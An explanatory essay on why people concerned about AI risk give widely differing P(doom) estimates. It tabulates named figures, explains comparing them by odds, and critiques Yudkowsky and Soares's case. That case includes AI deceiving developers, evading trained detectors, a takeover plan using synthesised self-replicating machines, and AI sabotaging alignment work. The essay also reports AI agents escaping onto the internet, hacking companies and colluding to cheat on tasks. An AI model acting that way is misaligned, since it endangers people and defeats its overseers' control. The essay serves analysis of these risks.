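# Why people who take AI risk seriously disagree about how likely catastrophe is

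## The estimates and what each is a probability of

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Through the 2000s and 2010s, the people who discussed this risk were mostly a small group of philosophers, programmers and computer scientists, many of them on the forum LessWrong. It became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning about it. By 2026, senior staff at the companies building the most capable systems were saying publicly that later systems might kill everyone.

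People who accept that this could happen disagree widely about how likely it is. Public lists put Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit in Berkeley, above 95%. In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed the philosopher William MacAskill at 3%. Both men think catastrophe is likely enough to deserve serious effort, so their disagreement is separate from the more familiar one with sceptics who think the risk is nil.

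People informally call such a number P(doom), short for "probability of doom". Tim Tyler, a programmer, seems to have used the term first, in a 2009 LessWrong comment, and according to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* it began as an inside joke. The probability is subjective. Someone who gives 20% is describing their own uncertainty, not how often doom has followed in comparable cases, since there are none. *What is "p(doom)"?* compares this to a sports fan who would bet at 4 to 1 against a team.

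People use "doom" to mean different things. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The extreme form of losing control is an AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values hold decisive power and people cannot remove them. A takeover could happen without killing anyone. Some of the other catastrophes that people count do not involve a takeover, since people could use AI to fight a far more destructive war or to set up a permanent dictatorship.

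The usual argument for worry is about superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at almost every task. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Developers who fail at this with a weak system can fix it, but with a superintelligence they may get no second attempt. How worried a person is therefore depends on how hard they think alignment is and how long they think researchers have to work on it. Beliefs about when AI of a given power will arrive are called timelines. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which might take months or decades and might happen smoothly or in a jump. Worry also depends on how a person expects governments and companies to respond, since people sometimes act on a danger they see coming.

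### Core commitments and auxiliary judgements

Some disagreements may go deeper than these. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science writing around 1970, observed that when scientists meet contrary evidence, they keep some beliefs and revise others. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path they had calculated with Newton's laws. They kept the laws, gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and so found Neptune. Lakatos called the beliefs a school holds fixed its "hard core" and the supporting beliefs it is willing to revise its "protective belt". Plainer terms are core commitments and auxiliary judgements.

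Timelines are an auxiliary judgement for nearly everyone in the AI debate, since people move their dates by years when a new model comes out and stay in the same camp. A core commitment might be the belief that training by present methods almost never produces an AI with the goals its trainers intended. Someone who held that belief firmly enough would explain each well-behaved model as too weak to be a fair test. If they were instead committed to the opposite view, that engineers can correct any technology step by step, they would explain each misbehaving model as a fault to be fixed. You can't tell from an estimate alone which kind of belief is behind it, because two people with estimates of 20% and 95% might share every core commitment and differ only over dates and politics.

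### Fourteen estimates

Public lists put one figure beside each name and usually leave out the event, the time span and the conditions it refers to. Some figures come from careful written work. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gave a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, reached about 5% in a 2021 report by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. Other figures are remarks in conversation, including Yudkowsky's most precise one. According to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a *New York Times* profile, he told the reporter at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him.

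| Person | When and where | Figure | Event | Time span | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | press report, September 2026 | 99.99% | "doom" | none reported | none reported |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | newspaper profile, September 2025 | 99.5% | AI kills the person he is talking to | none reported | none in the remark |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | public list, December 2023 | above 80% | "doom" | none reported | none reported |
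| Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project | podcast, April 2025 | 70–80% | "doom" | none reported | none reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | post on X, October 2026 | 50% | "doom" | none reported | someone builds superintelligence |
| Paul Christiano, former head of alignment at OpenAI | blog post, April 2023 | 46%, 22% or 20% | irreversibly damaged future; AI takeover; most humans dead | ten years from powerful AI (no strict limit for takeover) | none; allows for efforts at prevention |
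| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | interview, September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none reported | none reported |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | interview, July 2023 | 20% | "catastrophic" outcome | a decade, for human-level AI to arrive | none; includes the chance that it does not arrive |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | interviews, June 2024 and August 2026 | 10–20% | human extinction | none reported | none; adjusted for other people's opinions |
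| Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead at Anthropic | post on X, September 2026 | above 10% | AI kills all humans | the next decade | none stated |
| Neel Nanda, research scientist at Google DeepMind | video, September 2026 | at least 10% | human extinction | none reported | none reported |
| Toby Ord | book, 2020 | 10% | existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | a hundred years | none; allows for the expected response |
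| Joe Carlsmith | report, 2021, revised 2022 | 5%, then above 10% | existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | to 2070 | none |
| William MacAskill | written comment, 2025 | 1–40% | AI takeover | none reported | none reported |

Only Christiano, Hubinger, Ord and Carlsmith specify both a definite event and a time span, and none of their estimates is near the top of the range. The figures above 70% are mostly the ones given with the least detail about either. This may reflect the occasions on which people gave them more than how carefully those people think, but it makes the most striking contrasts on any list the hardest to interpret.

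Ord and Hubinger both put the risk at around 10%, but Ord's estimate covers a century and Hubinger's covers a decade. If Hubinger's risk recurred in each of ten decades, it would add up to about 65%. If Ord's 10% were spread evenly across the century, each decade would get about 1%. Neither man thinks the risk is spread evenly, so these figures only illustrate how much the time span can matter. Ord also wrote before GPT-4, and his estimate covers a broader event than Hubinger's because it includes catastrophes that leave people alive.

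People whose overall estimates differ can also agree on a narrower question. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told the podcast *Doom Debates* in 2025 that his P(doom) was about 12% and that he put extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A LessWrong commenter who thought Buterin overconfident gave 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050. They hardly differ on extinction by 2050, but they disagree about how likely doom is after that date or without extinction.

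Estimates can also differ because some are conditional. Irving's 50% assumes that someone builds superintelligence. A reader who accepts that estimate and thinks there is a 60% chance that anyone builds it should put the overall risk at 30%, leaving aside catastrophes from lesser systems. Someone who expects a worldwide ban to hold could also accept Irving's estimate and still put the overall risk at 5%.

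### Christiano's breakdown

Christiano wrote his April 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, because people kept asking him for one number but meant different things by it. He uses "powerful AI" to mean AI good enough to make human labour obsolete. A reader later charted his answers in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*.

| Event | Probability | How it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build, 7% from smarter systems that those systems go on to build |
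| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through takeover, 9% through other causes such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without takeover, 15% other ways, such as permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

The last row does not list the 11% for deaths through takeover separately, because the 22% already includes it. More than half of the 46% comes from outcomes other than AI systems seizing power. In roughly half of the takeovers Christiano imagined, most people were still alive ten years after powerful AI arrived. He counts the ten years from when that AI exists, so his two ten-year figures do not depend on when he expects it to arrive. Hubinger's and Carlsmith's figures are tied to calendar dates, so they do depend on their timelines.

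List-makers often reduce Christiano's estimates to "50%". *The Independent* ran that figure in a headline in May 2023, two months after the Astral Codex Ten list had him at 10–20%. He need not have changed his mind in between, since the 10–20% is close to his figure for takeover and the 50% is close to his figure for any irreversible damage. One well-informed reader, who put irreversible damage at 80–90%, replied to the post that he had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%, so much of the gap between them was a misunderstanding.

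Christiano warned against relying on the numbers, which he said had about half a significant figure. On different days he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question with no new evidence. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his work. In the comments he added that he had allowed for people trying to prevent the outcome in all the estimates. If nobody made any effort to avoid takeover, he would raise the 15% to about 50%. Eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely if nobody ever made any effort. He doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent scenario, and said the answers depend a great deal on exactly what it means.

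He has since become more pessimistic. By September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

### The statements of September 2026

Chivers was writing in the week that P(doom) became a popular subject. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade." Hubinger publicly agreed. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He thought the risk from present models was low, but worried about superintelligence arising from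 recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones.

Another colleague, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, wrote that "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" could come in the next few years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

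These statements came within days of each other from people who had worked at the same company, but they describe different things. Coxon's deadline was about 2030 and Hubinger's about 2036. Marks included outcomes other than extinction. Only Hubinger gave a probability. The news coverage did not preserve these differences. Axios opened its report with a warning that AI "could destroy humans this decade", which fits Coxon better than Hubinger. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, changed "more than 10%" to 10%, and the summary published with the article added "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not set. A reader who took that condition literally would conclude that the overall risk, allowing for safeguards, was lower than Hubinger stated.

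Nanda gave his estimate at the end of the month, in a set of video testimonies that the non-profit Palisade Research collected from current and former lab staff. He put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

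### Comparing estimates by their odds

Odds are a better measure of differences like these than percentages. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 50% is even odds, 80% is 4 to 1, 95% is 19 to 1 and 5% is 1 to 19.

Odds are preferable to percentages for comparing estimates because evidence multiplies odds. Suppose two people come across a finding that is four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that is not. The first starts at even odds (50%) and moves to 4 to 1 (80%). The second starts at 1 to 19 (5%) and moves to 4 to 19 (about 17%). Both learned the same thing and gave it the same weight, so their odds rose by the same factor of four, even though the first person's estimate rose by 30 percentage points and the second's by 12.

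By this measure, getting from 5% to 95% means multiplying the odds by 361. Getting from Christiano's 22% for takeover to 95% means multiplying them by about 67. Near certainty the percentages are especially misleading. One public list gives Yampolskiy a range from 99.9% to 99.999999%, and a reader could be forgiven for seeing a single opinion there, but the two ends differ in odds by a factor of about 100,000. MacAskill's 1–40% spans a factor of 66, nearly as much as separates Christiano's 22% from 95%. (He was illustrating what he meant by a risk that is high without being extremely high, so the ends are not rival forecasts.)

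### Whether the numbers mean anything

Critics have argued that such comparisons are a waste of time. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (January 2024), complained that nobody using the term says which outcomes count, over what period, or whether the number assumes that someone has built human-level AI. He argued that giving a P(doom) mainly signals that one belongs to the group that has thought about the risk.

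Yudkowsky, who is known for having one of the highest numbers, largely agrees. He compares the figure's social role to that of a "weird astrological sign". *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* collects his other objections. He says that people with the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen, and that most have no training in calibration, the skill of giving probabilities that match how often things turn out true. He also argues that a useful figure would be conditional on some action, because the point is to choose between actions. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Nanda has at least once refused to give an interviewer a number, saying that asking for off-the-cuff figures "falsely implies that they matter more than they do".

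Tim Harford, an economist from outside the field, took up the question after Hubinger's post. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) starts from the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting and who found that many experts make predictions too vague to be proved wrong. Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Harford points out that waiting is no use when the forecast is that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to check it. He suspects that people often give a P(doom) to make small talk or get attention.

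Stating the event, the date and the condition is a fairly good answer to the complaint that the estimates are vague. Hubinger's post does most of this in a dozen words. Christiano's breakdown does it at length, so a reader who disagrees with him can say whether the problem is the 15%, the 7% or the 9%. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's thread, one participant objected that P(doom) combines takeover, extinction and the loss of all future value, while others thought it perfectly reasonable to ask about the probability of AI takeover. Another suggestion was to separate the risk of building superintelligence soon, with present techniques, from the risk all things considered. A fair reply was that developers will not build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first number may be too high, and people will then quote it as if it were the second.

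The charge of group signalling is harder to dismiss, though it applies to some uses of the number more than others. Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates* and asks every guest for a P(doom), concedes that arguing over whether the number is 30% or 70% would achieve little. He defends the question because more than a third of his guests answer below 10% or above 90%, and he finds that their policy views often follow from that. This crude sorting is useful in an interview, but it does not help much with proponents, most of whom are between those figures or just above 90%.

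Stating the question precisely does not make the answer checkable. The Cosmos Institute contrasts P(doom) with the work of John Graunt, who in 1662 calculated from London parish records that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation, but nobody can do that for Hubinger's 10%. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that people who give such probabilities are "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Tetlock is now involved in a project that partly addresses this problem. In it, AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI causes losses of various sizes, starting at a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People can observe the smaller losses, so a forecaster's record on them may be some evidence of accuracy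 on the larger ones. So far those forecasters put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

The figures are rough reports of belief. They are good enough for asking why the beliefs differ, provided the differences are large compared with the roughness. Christiano's own estimate varies from day to day between 33% and 66%, a factor of about four in odds, so a gap of that size between two people might be due only to mood.

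### The gap after matching the questions

The gap between Christiano and Yudkowsky is larger than that, whichever of Christiano's estimates is used. Lists that put Christiano at 50% and Yudkowsky at 95% imply a 19-fold difference in odds. The difference is larger when both estimates are for the same event. Yudkowsky is forecasting that AI takes control and kills people, and Christiano's 2023 estimates for those events were 22% and 20%. Yudkowsky's odds are 67 times the first and 76 times the second.

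The gap narrows again when the estimates share a similar condition. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, makes a conditional claim. As quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, it applies if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". Irving's 50% also assumes superintelligence, but he did not restrict the techniques. Christiano's figure for takeover by human-built systems rose to about 50% when he imagined nobody trying to prevent it, though he did not assume that superintelligence would be built. In both cases, the remaining gap is between even odds and 95%, or 19 to 1. Using Yudkowsky's 99.5% instead of 95% makes the higher odds 199 to 1.

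A factor of 19 could come from several smaller disagreements rather than different fundamental outlooks. If timelines, takeoff, the difficulty of alignment and the expected human response acted independently, each would have to multiply the odds by only a little over two. Someone who thought alignment was somewhat harder than Irving does, and governments somewhat slower, would already differ from him by part of that factor. But assuming superintelligence from the start removes most of the disagreement about its arrival date from the comparison, so the other three would each have to multiply the odds by about 2.7.

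## Yudkowsky and Soares on why catastrophe is nearly certain

Yudkowsky and Soares reach a 95% chance of catastrophe through a single argument, which starts from how developers train AI and concludes that everyone dies. *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), revises a list of difficulties that Yudkowsky posted on LessWrong in June 2022. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.) Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book makes the same case for general readers. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is a shorter account, and Yudkowsky and Soares were among its named authors when Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) reposted it on LessWrong.

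### What the claim assumes

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out the condition that developers use something like current techniques. *Book Review*, a review on LessWrong, restores the condition and accepts the claim with one change, adding "probably" before "dies". This is a bigger change than it looks, because "probably" can mean either 60% or 95%, which are odds of 1.5 to 1 and 19 to 1.

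Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible. In *AGI Ruin*, he guesses that if people received a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work, they could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this to the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks passed their signals through a curve called a sigmoid, which worked badly in networks with many layers. Researchers eventually got much better results from a simpler function that replaces negative numbers with zero. He thinks alignment may have similarly simple fixes, but he expects the first superintelligence to arrive before anyone has found them.

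Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. He would accept an AGI that did some enormously useful job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He thinks anyone who could bring the chance of total extinction clearly below certainty could get it under 5% with only slightly more effort. This helps explain why his estimate is so extreme. If nearly all the difficulty lies in that first step, only someone unsure whether developers will manage it would give a middling estimate, and Yudkowsky is almost sure they won't.

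The argument also assumes that AI will go well past human ability. MIRI points to the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never having beaten the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and giving an AI ten times the computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips. Most people who take AI risk seriously accept this assumption, so it explains little of their disagreement about how likely catastrophe is.

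### Training and goals

To train a neural network, developers score its outputs and adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, to raise the scores. The score depends only on what the network does, and many different settings could produce the same good behaviour in training but quite different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose one model is helpful because its goals include the welfare of its users, and another because being helpful is for now the best way to get something else. While both are being helpful, developers cannot distinguish them by their scores.

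Yudkowsky's main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favored our ancestors only according to how well they passed on their genes, and the result was a species that invented contraception. In *AGI Ruin* he gives this case great weight because it is the only one in which such a process has produced general intelligence.

Yudkowsky also explains why he expects an AI's abilities to turn out well when its goals don't. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but it doesn't correct a goal that matches the developers' intentions on every training example and departs from them later. The people who score the AI's answers also make predictable mistakes, so a system that learned to maximise their approval would learn to exploit those mistakes. A powerful one could deceive the scorers or replace them. He concludes that once abilities begin to carry over to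 new situations, they carry over further than good goals do.

In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, restates the argument without appealing to evolution. Training for success, he writes, tends to produce a tangle of internal drives that happen to balance out to produce good performance. He thinks today's models show signs of this, and that developers mask the problems without fixing their causes. One of his examples is a model carefully trained to stay within certain limits that breaks them as soon as a user switches to Portuguese.

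The argument so far supports serious risk, but not near certainty. A process that leaves the goals open might still produce acceptable ones fairly often, especially when developers are deliberately steering it, as evolution never did. Near certainty requires acceptable goals to be so rare that neither luck nor deliberate effort is likely to produce them. Bensinger grants that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked, but thinks they are very unlikely to be enough in a race. He also quotes a 2025 comment in which Yudkowsky says he does not expect even a near miss, such as an AI that values love and happiness but leaves out music. Yudkowsky expects goals that look roughly right on the training examples but are best satisfied, outside them, by something very far from what anyone hoped for. If so, lucky success is improbable, but this is a strong claim about how far off the goals will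 be, and proponents disagree about whether the behaviour of current models counts against it.

### What a superintelligence with the wrong goals would do

Two older ideas connect wrong goals to human deaths. Orthogonality is the claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a very intelligent AI need not be kind. Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain resources, improve itself and avoid being switched off. The standard example in *AGI Ruin* is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have reason to kill people even without any hostility toward them, because it could turn the atoms in their bodies into paperclips and because they might try to stop it.

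*One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, 2026), a post marking the book's first anniversary, describes events that look like a weak form of this. AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet in the spring of 2026, and in July they began hacking other companies. The agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Resources and internet access are useful for almost any task, so instrumental convergence predicts this sort of behaviour. The incidents are decent evidence for the tendency, but they can't show how far a much more capable system would take it.

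Yudkowsky counts any survivors as success, so this part of the argument must show that an AI would almost certainly leave no one alive. An AI that cared about people only slightly might keep some of them alive if doing so barely hindered its other goals. Extinction is therefore nearly certain only if almost every goal that training could produce gives people no weight, or too little to outweigh even that slight hindrance.

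The argument also requires that taking over suit the AI better than cooperating. In his review of the book, MacAskill suggested that a paperclip-maker might be risk-averse and so prefer a guaranteed income from humans to a gamble on seizing everything. Bensinger answers that leaving people in charge is also a gamble for the AI, since they could build a less cautious rival, and that once the AI was confident of winning, it would have no reason to keep its promises. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with alien drives would turn down chances to take power, but he still calls relying on that "extremely dangerous". Both views fit his estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe, which is above 10% and well short of 95%.

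Finally, the AI has to be able to defeat humanity. Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* is an AI that emails DNA sequences to companies that turn them into proteins, and persuades or bribes someone to mix the results. The mixture builds tiny machines that copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bodies and kill everyone at the same moment. He offers this as a minimum, since a system much smarter than he is would presumably find a better plan, so his argument doesn't depend on this one working. He also doubts that several superintelligences would keep one another in check. He expects that twenty with different goals would make a deal with each other that excluded humanity.

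### From weak systems to strong ones

Developers have to train a system while it is too weak to be dangerous, because they cannot let a superintelligence try to kill people and then penalize it for trying. They have to hope that the good behaviour lasts when the system becomes strong. *AGI Ruin* gives several reasons to expect that it won't.

An AI system faces a real choice between obeying its developers and overpowering them only once it is capable enough to succeed. Developers can simulate that choice for a weaker system and train it to choose well, but Yudkowsky expects this training to produce superficial fixes that fail when the system thinks in new ways.

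Some problems may also hide others. Yudkowsky expects that a highly capable AI will behave well in order to deceive its developers. He suggests that, if we know nothing else about when problems appear, we might guess that deception emerges about halfway through them. Roughly half of the problems would then first appear after the AI had begun to hide things. This estimate depends heavily on the guess about timing. If deception came last, developers would at least have seen the other problems before they had to deal with it.

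Checking the AI's internal workings may not solve this either. If developers build a detector for bad intentions and train the AI until the detector stops going off, they have trained it partly to have better intentions and partly to have intentions the detector misses.

Yudkowsky expects many safeguards to fail at about the same time when AI abilities grow quickly, and he again uses human history as evidence. The gap between what evolution selected for and what people wanted opened up late and quickly, along with technologies such as contraception, rather than straight after the invention of farming.

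Bensinger, drawing on the book, offers an analogy that does not depend on fast gains. A ruler worries about a coup, so he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but a coup still becomes possible on some particular day, and earlier tests of the general's loyalty may be a poor guide to what he does after that.

This is good support for the view that safety methods might fail at the crucial point. But near certainty also requires that no method carries over well enough, including those that developers design for this problem, and that earlier systems give too little warning for anyone to invent better ones. A general may also be loyal, and a ruler who has watched him for years knows something about whether he is, even without having seen him command a full army. Proponents disagree about how much the ruler knows.

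### One try

Engineers usually learn by failing, and Yudkowsky thinks researchers with unlimited attempts would work out alignment within a hundred years. He says most of the danger comes from not getting those attempts, because a sufficiently powerful AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone the first time. People can still study failures in weaker systems beforehand. The incidents of 2026 were failures of this kind, since people survived and could investigate them.

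In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also supposes that within two years of the leading developer having an AI that could destroy the world, five others will have one. He argues that a careful leader therefore cannot stop at a weak, safe system. He compares such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but does not prevent a careless rival from ending the world six months later. The leader would have to use AI for what he calls a "pivotal" task, one drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system. His example, which he does not recommend, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He thinks any AI capable of such a task would be dangerous, so the leader would need to have solved alignment already.

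That reasoning reaches near certainty only with two assumptions. One is that no weaker AI could help people out of the situation, for instance by doing alignment research or by making a treaty easier to enforce. The other is that an AI's first serious attempt to take over will succeed. If an AI overestimated its chances, tried too early and lost, developers would get a second try and governments would probably respond very differently.

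Near certainty can look hard or easy to reach, depending on whether one starts from what extinction requires or what survival requires. If extinction required four steps and each was 90% likely given the ones before it, the total would be 66%, and to reach 95% each step would have to be nearly 99% likely. Yudkowsky distrusts this way of multiplying steps, a dispute that Carlsmith's report later made prominent. But if survival requires developers to solve ten separate problems, and they have a 70% chance of solving each one on the first try, they have less than a 3% chance of solving them all. Yudkowsky's list encourages this second calculation, which exaggerates the danger if the problems are related, because people skilled enough to solve one would be more likely to solve the rest.

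### The chance that nobody builds it

The overall probability of catastrophe also depends on the chance that superintelligence is built by roughly current methods, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't put a number on that. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the book's online supplement, adds a reason for preferring conditional figures to a single P(doom). Someone with a high number may think the world can't prevent catastrophe, or that it can but won't. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that if most people mean "won't" and everybody hears "can't", high numbers will help cause a preventable disaster.

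They have not always sounded so hopeful about preventing catastrophe. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The announcement was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but in *AGI Ruin* he argued seriously that agreement among the leading developers would only buy time unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide. MIRI now campaigns for roughly such a halt, and *The Problem* claims that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe.

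The missing probability of a halt matters when people quote Yudkowsky's estimates. A reader who accepts a 95% chance of catastrophe without a lasting worldwide halt, and thinks such a halt is as likely as not, should put the overall risk at about 48%. Yudkowsky's 99.5% estimate did not assume that there would be no halt. Taken literally, it leaves a 0.5% chance that anything, including a treaty, would save the reporter he was talking to. Someone could still campaign for a treaty at those odds, but the remark is a poor guide to what the book claims.

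### Yampolskiy's 99.9%

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives even higher figures. The headline of VladTV's June 2026 interview, *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy*, puts his estimate at 99.9%. He argues that people cannot control a superintelligence indefinitely. They could not fully predict or understand a system smarter than themselves, so they could never be sure it was safe. It would keep learning and changing, so their control would have to survive every new version and situation, and a single serious lapse might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

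The near certainty in an argument like that comes largely from the length of time it covers. If people had a 1% chance of losing control each year, the risk would be 63% after a century and would pass 99.9% after about 690 years. At 5% a year, it would take about 135 years to pass 99.9%. Someone could therefore accept the argument and still think that the next decade will probably be fine. Near certainty also depends on the yearly risk staying above some minimum. If people got better at control quickly enough, the total risk could level off well below 100%.

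Yudkowsky sees the danger as concentrated in the first critical try at alignment. The textbook from the future that he imagines would largely remove it, since an AI with the right goals might not need anyone to control it. Yampolskiy would have to ask whether the AI would keep those goals as it changed. A convincing solution to alignment ought to lower Yudkowsky's estimate sharply, but Yampolskiy would first need a reason to think the solution was permanent.

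Yudkowsky also rejects the highest estimates. After Hinton said that Yudkowsky put the probability of catastrophe at 99.999%, a note in the book's supplement corrected this and called that figure "an insane degree of confidence".

### The objection that the world will have changed

Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety and once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, liked the book and recommends it to general readers. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he says he is "quite sympathetic" to something like the claim that superintelligence built with today's techniques would kill everyone. He objects that they slide from that claim to the one in the book's title, which isn't limited to today's techniques.

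Shlegeris sees two ways to justify that move. One is to argue that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, perhaps because it will arrive very soon. He doesn't think Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this, since they don't take a position on when it will arrive. The other is to argue that the world will have changed by then but that the changes won't matter. Researchers may have had fairly powerful AI for years, and will have seen their systems do unintended things with noticeably bad results. Shlegeris thinks these changes offer many chances to reduce the risk, and that the book has almost nothing on why they don't. He would gladly support the weaker claim that it is unclear whether humanity will survive.

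MacAskill makes a similar point, quoted in Bensinger's reply. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether humans can align a vastly superior AI, because they would first have to align a system slightly below human level, then use it to help align the next, more capable one, and so on. He puts existential risk from AI at 1–10%, but warns that the figure depends on what one means.

Bensinger replied, speaking for himself and not for Yudkowsky and Soares. He says that present alignment work is insufficient, not that it is irrelevant, and that slower progress helps only as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. In the book's disaster story, AI progress stalls for a time at around human level, so the case does not depend on a sudden jump. He expects humans and weaker AIs to make "basically none" of the necessary progress if companies race ahead. An AI asked to solve alignment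 might be as stumped as its developers, confidently wrong, or visibly useless. An AI clever enough to solve it would probably also notice that its goals differ from ours, and might work against its developers.

This answers the charge that the authors have ignored gradual progress, but it is less successful at supporting a 95% chance of catastrophe. The argument now depends on there being no middle range in which an AI is capable enough to help with alignment but not yet able or inclined to sabotage the work. Bensinger has reasons to doubt that such a range exists, but he calls his list of outcomes a "basic guess". A reader who sees even a 20% chance that the range exists and is enough to prevent catastrophe could not use this argument to reach an estimate above 80%.

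MacAskill pressed the same weakness, asking how anyone could be so confident that all the available work will fail, including work done with AI help and in extra time that people manage to buy. Another participant asked how he could be so confident that it would succeed. That is a fair challenge to an estimate of 1%, but it does not justify an estimate of 95%. Bensinger had already argued that MacAskill's hopes rest on several doubtful premises, that it is hard to be more than 90% sure of all of them, and that nobody would put their family on a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. MacAskill replied that a 10% chance of ruin is not what the book argues for. He is right, though a 10% chance would still be unacceptably high.

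The exchange was partly a misunderstanding. Bensinger thought MacAskill was telling governments to sit back, but MacAskill replied that he wants the option of slowing AI down and thinks the present situation is crazy. Bensinger told Shlegeris that he cared overwhelmingly more about agreement on slowdowns and on monitoring computing power than about whether the risk was 20–50% or something worse.

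### A newcomer's reading

In January 2025, the mathematician Timothy Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. Gowers's main argument then was roughly that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calls this a "layer-1" argument, the kind that occurs to people when they first think about a subject and that already has well-known replies.

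Gowers began to read seriously about AI risk after Jacob Tsimerman, a fellow Fields medallist, left mathematical research for AI safety and asked him to join the advisory panel of a new institute. He had put off reading the book, partly because he feared it would leave him with moral duties he didn't want. When somebody gave him a copy at a conference dinner, he finished it within 24 hours. He found it better than the reviews had suggested, and it helped him organise his thoughts.

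Gowers now wants more people to take the risk seriously, and hopes that readers who dismiss it for layer-1 reasons will at least look up the replies. He gives no probability and says he is "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular position. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The result is the same whether the initial chance is 5% or 95%.

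## Christiano's estimate and why it rose

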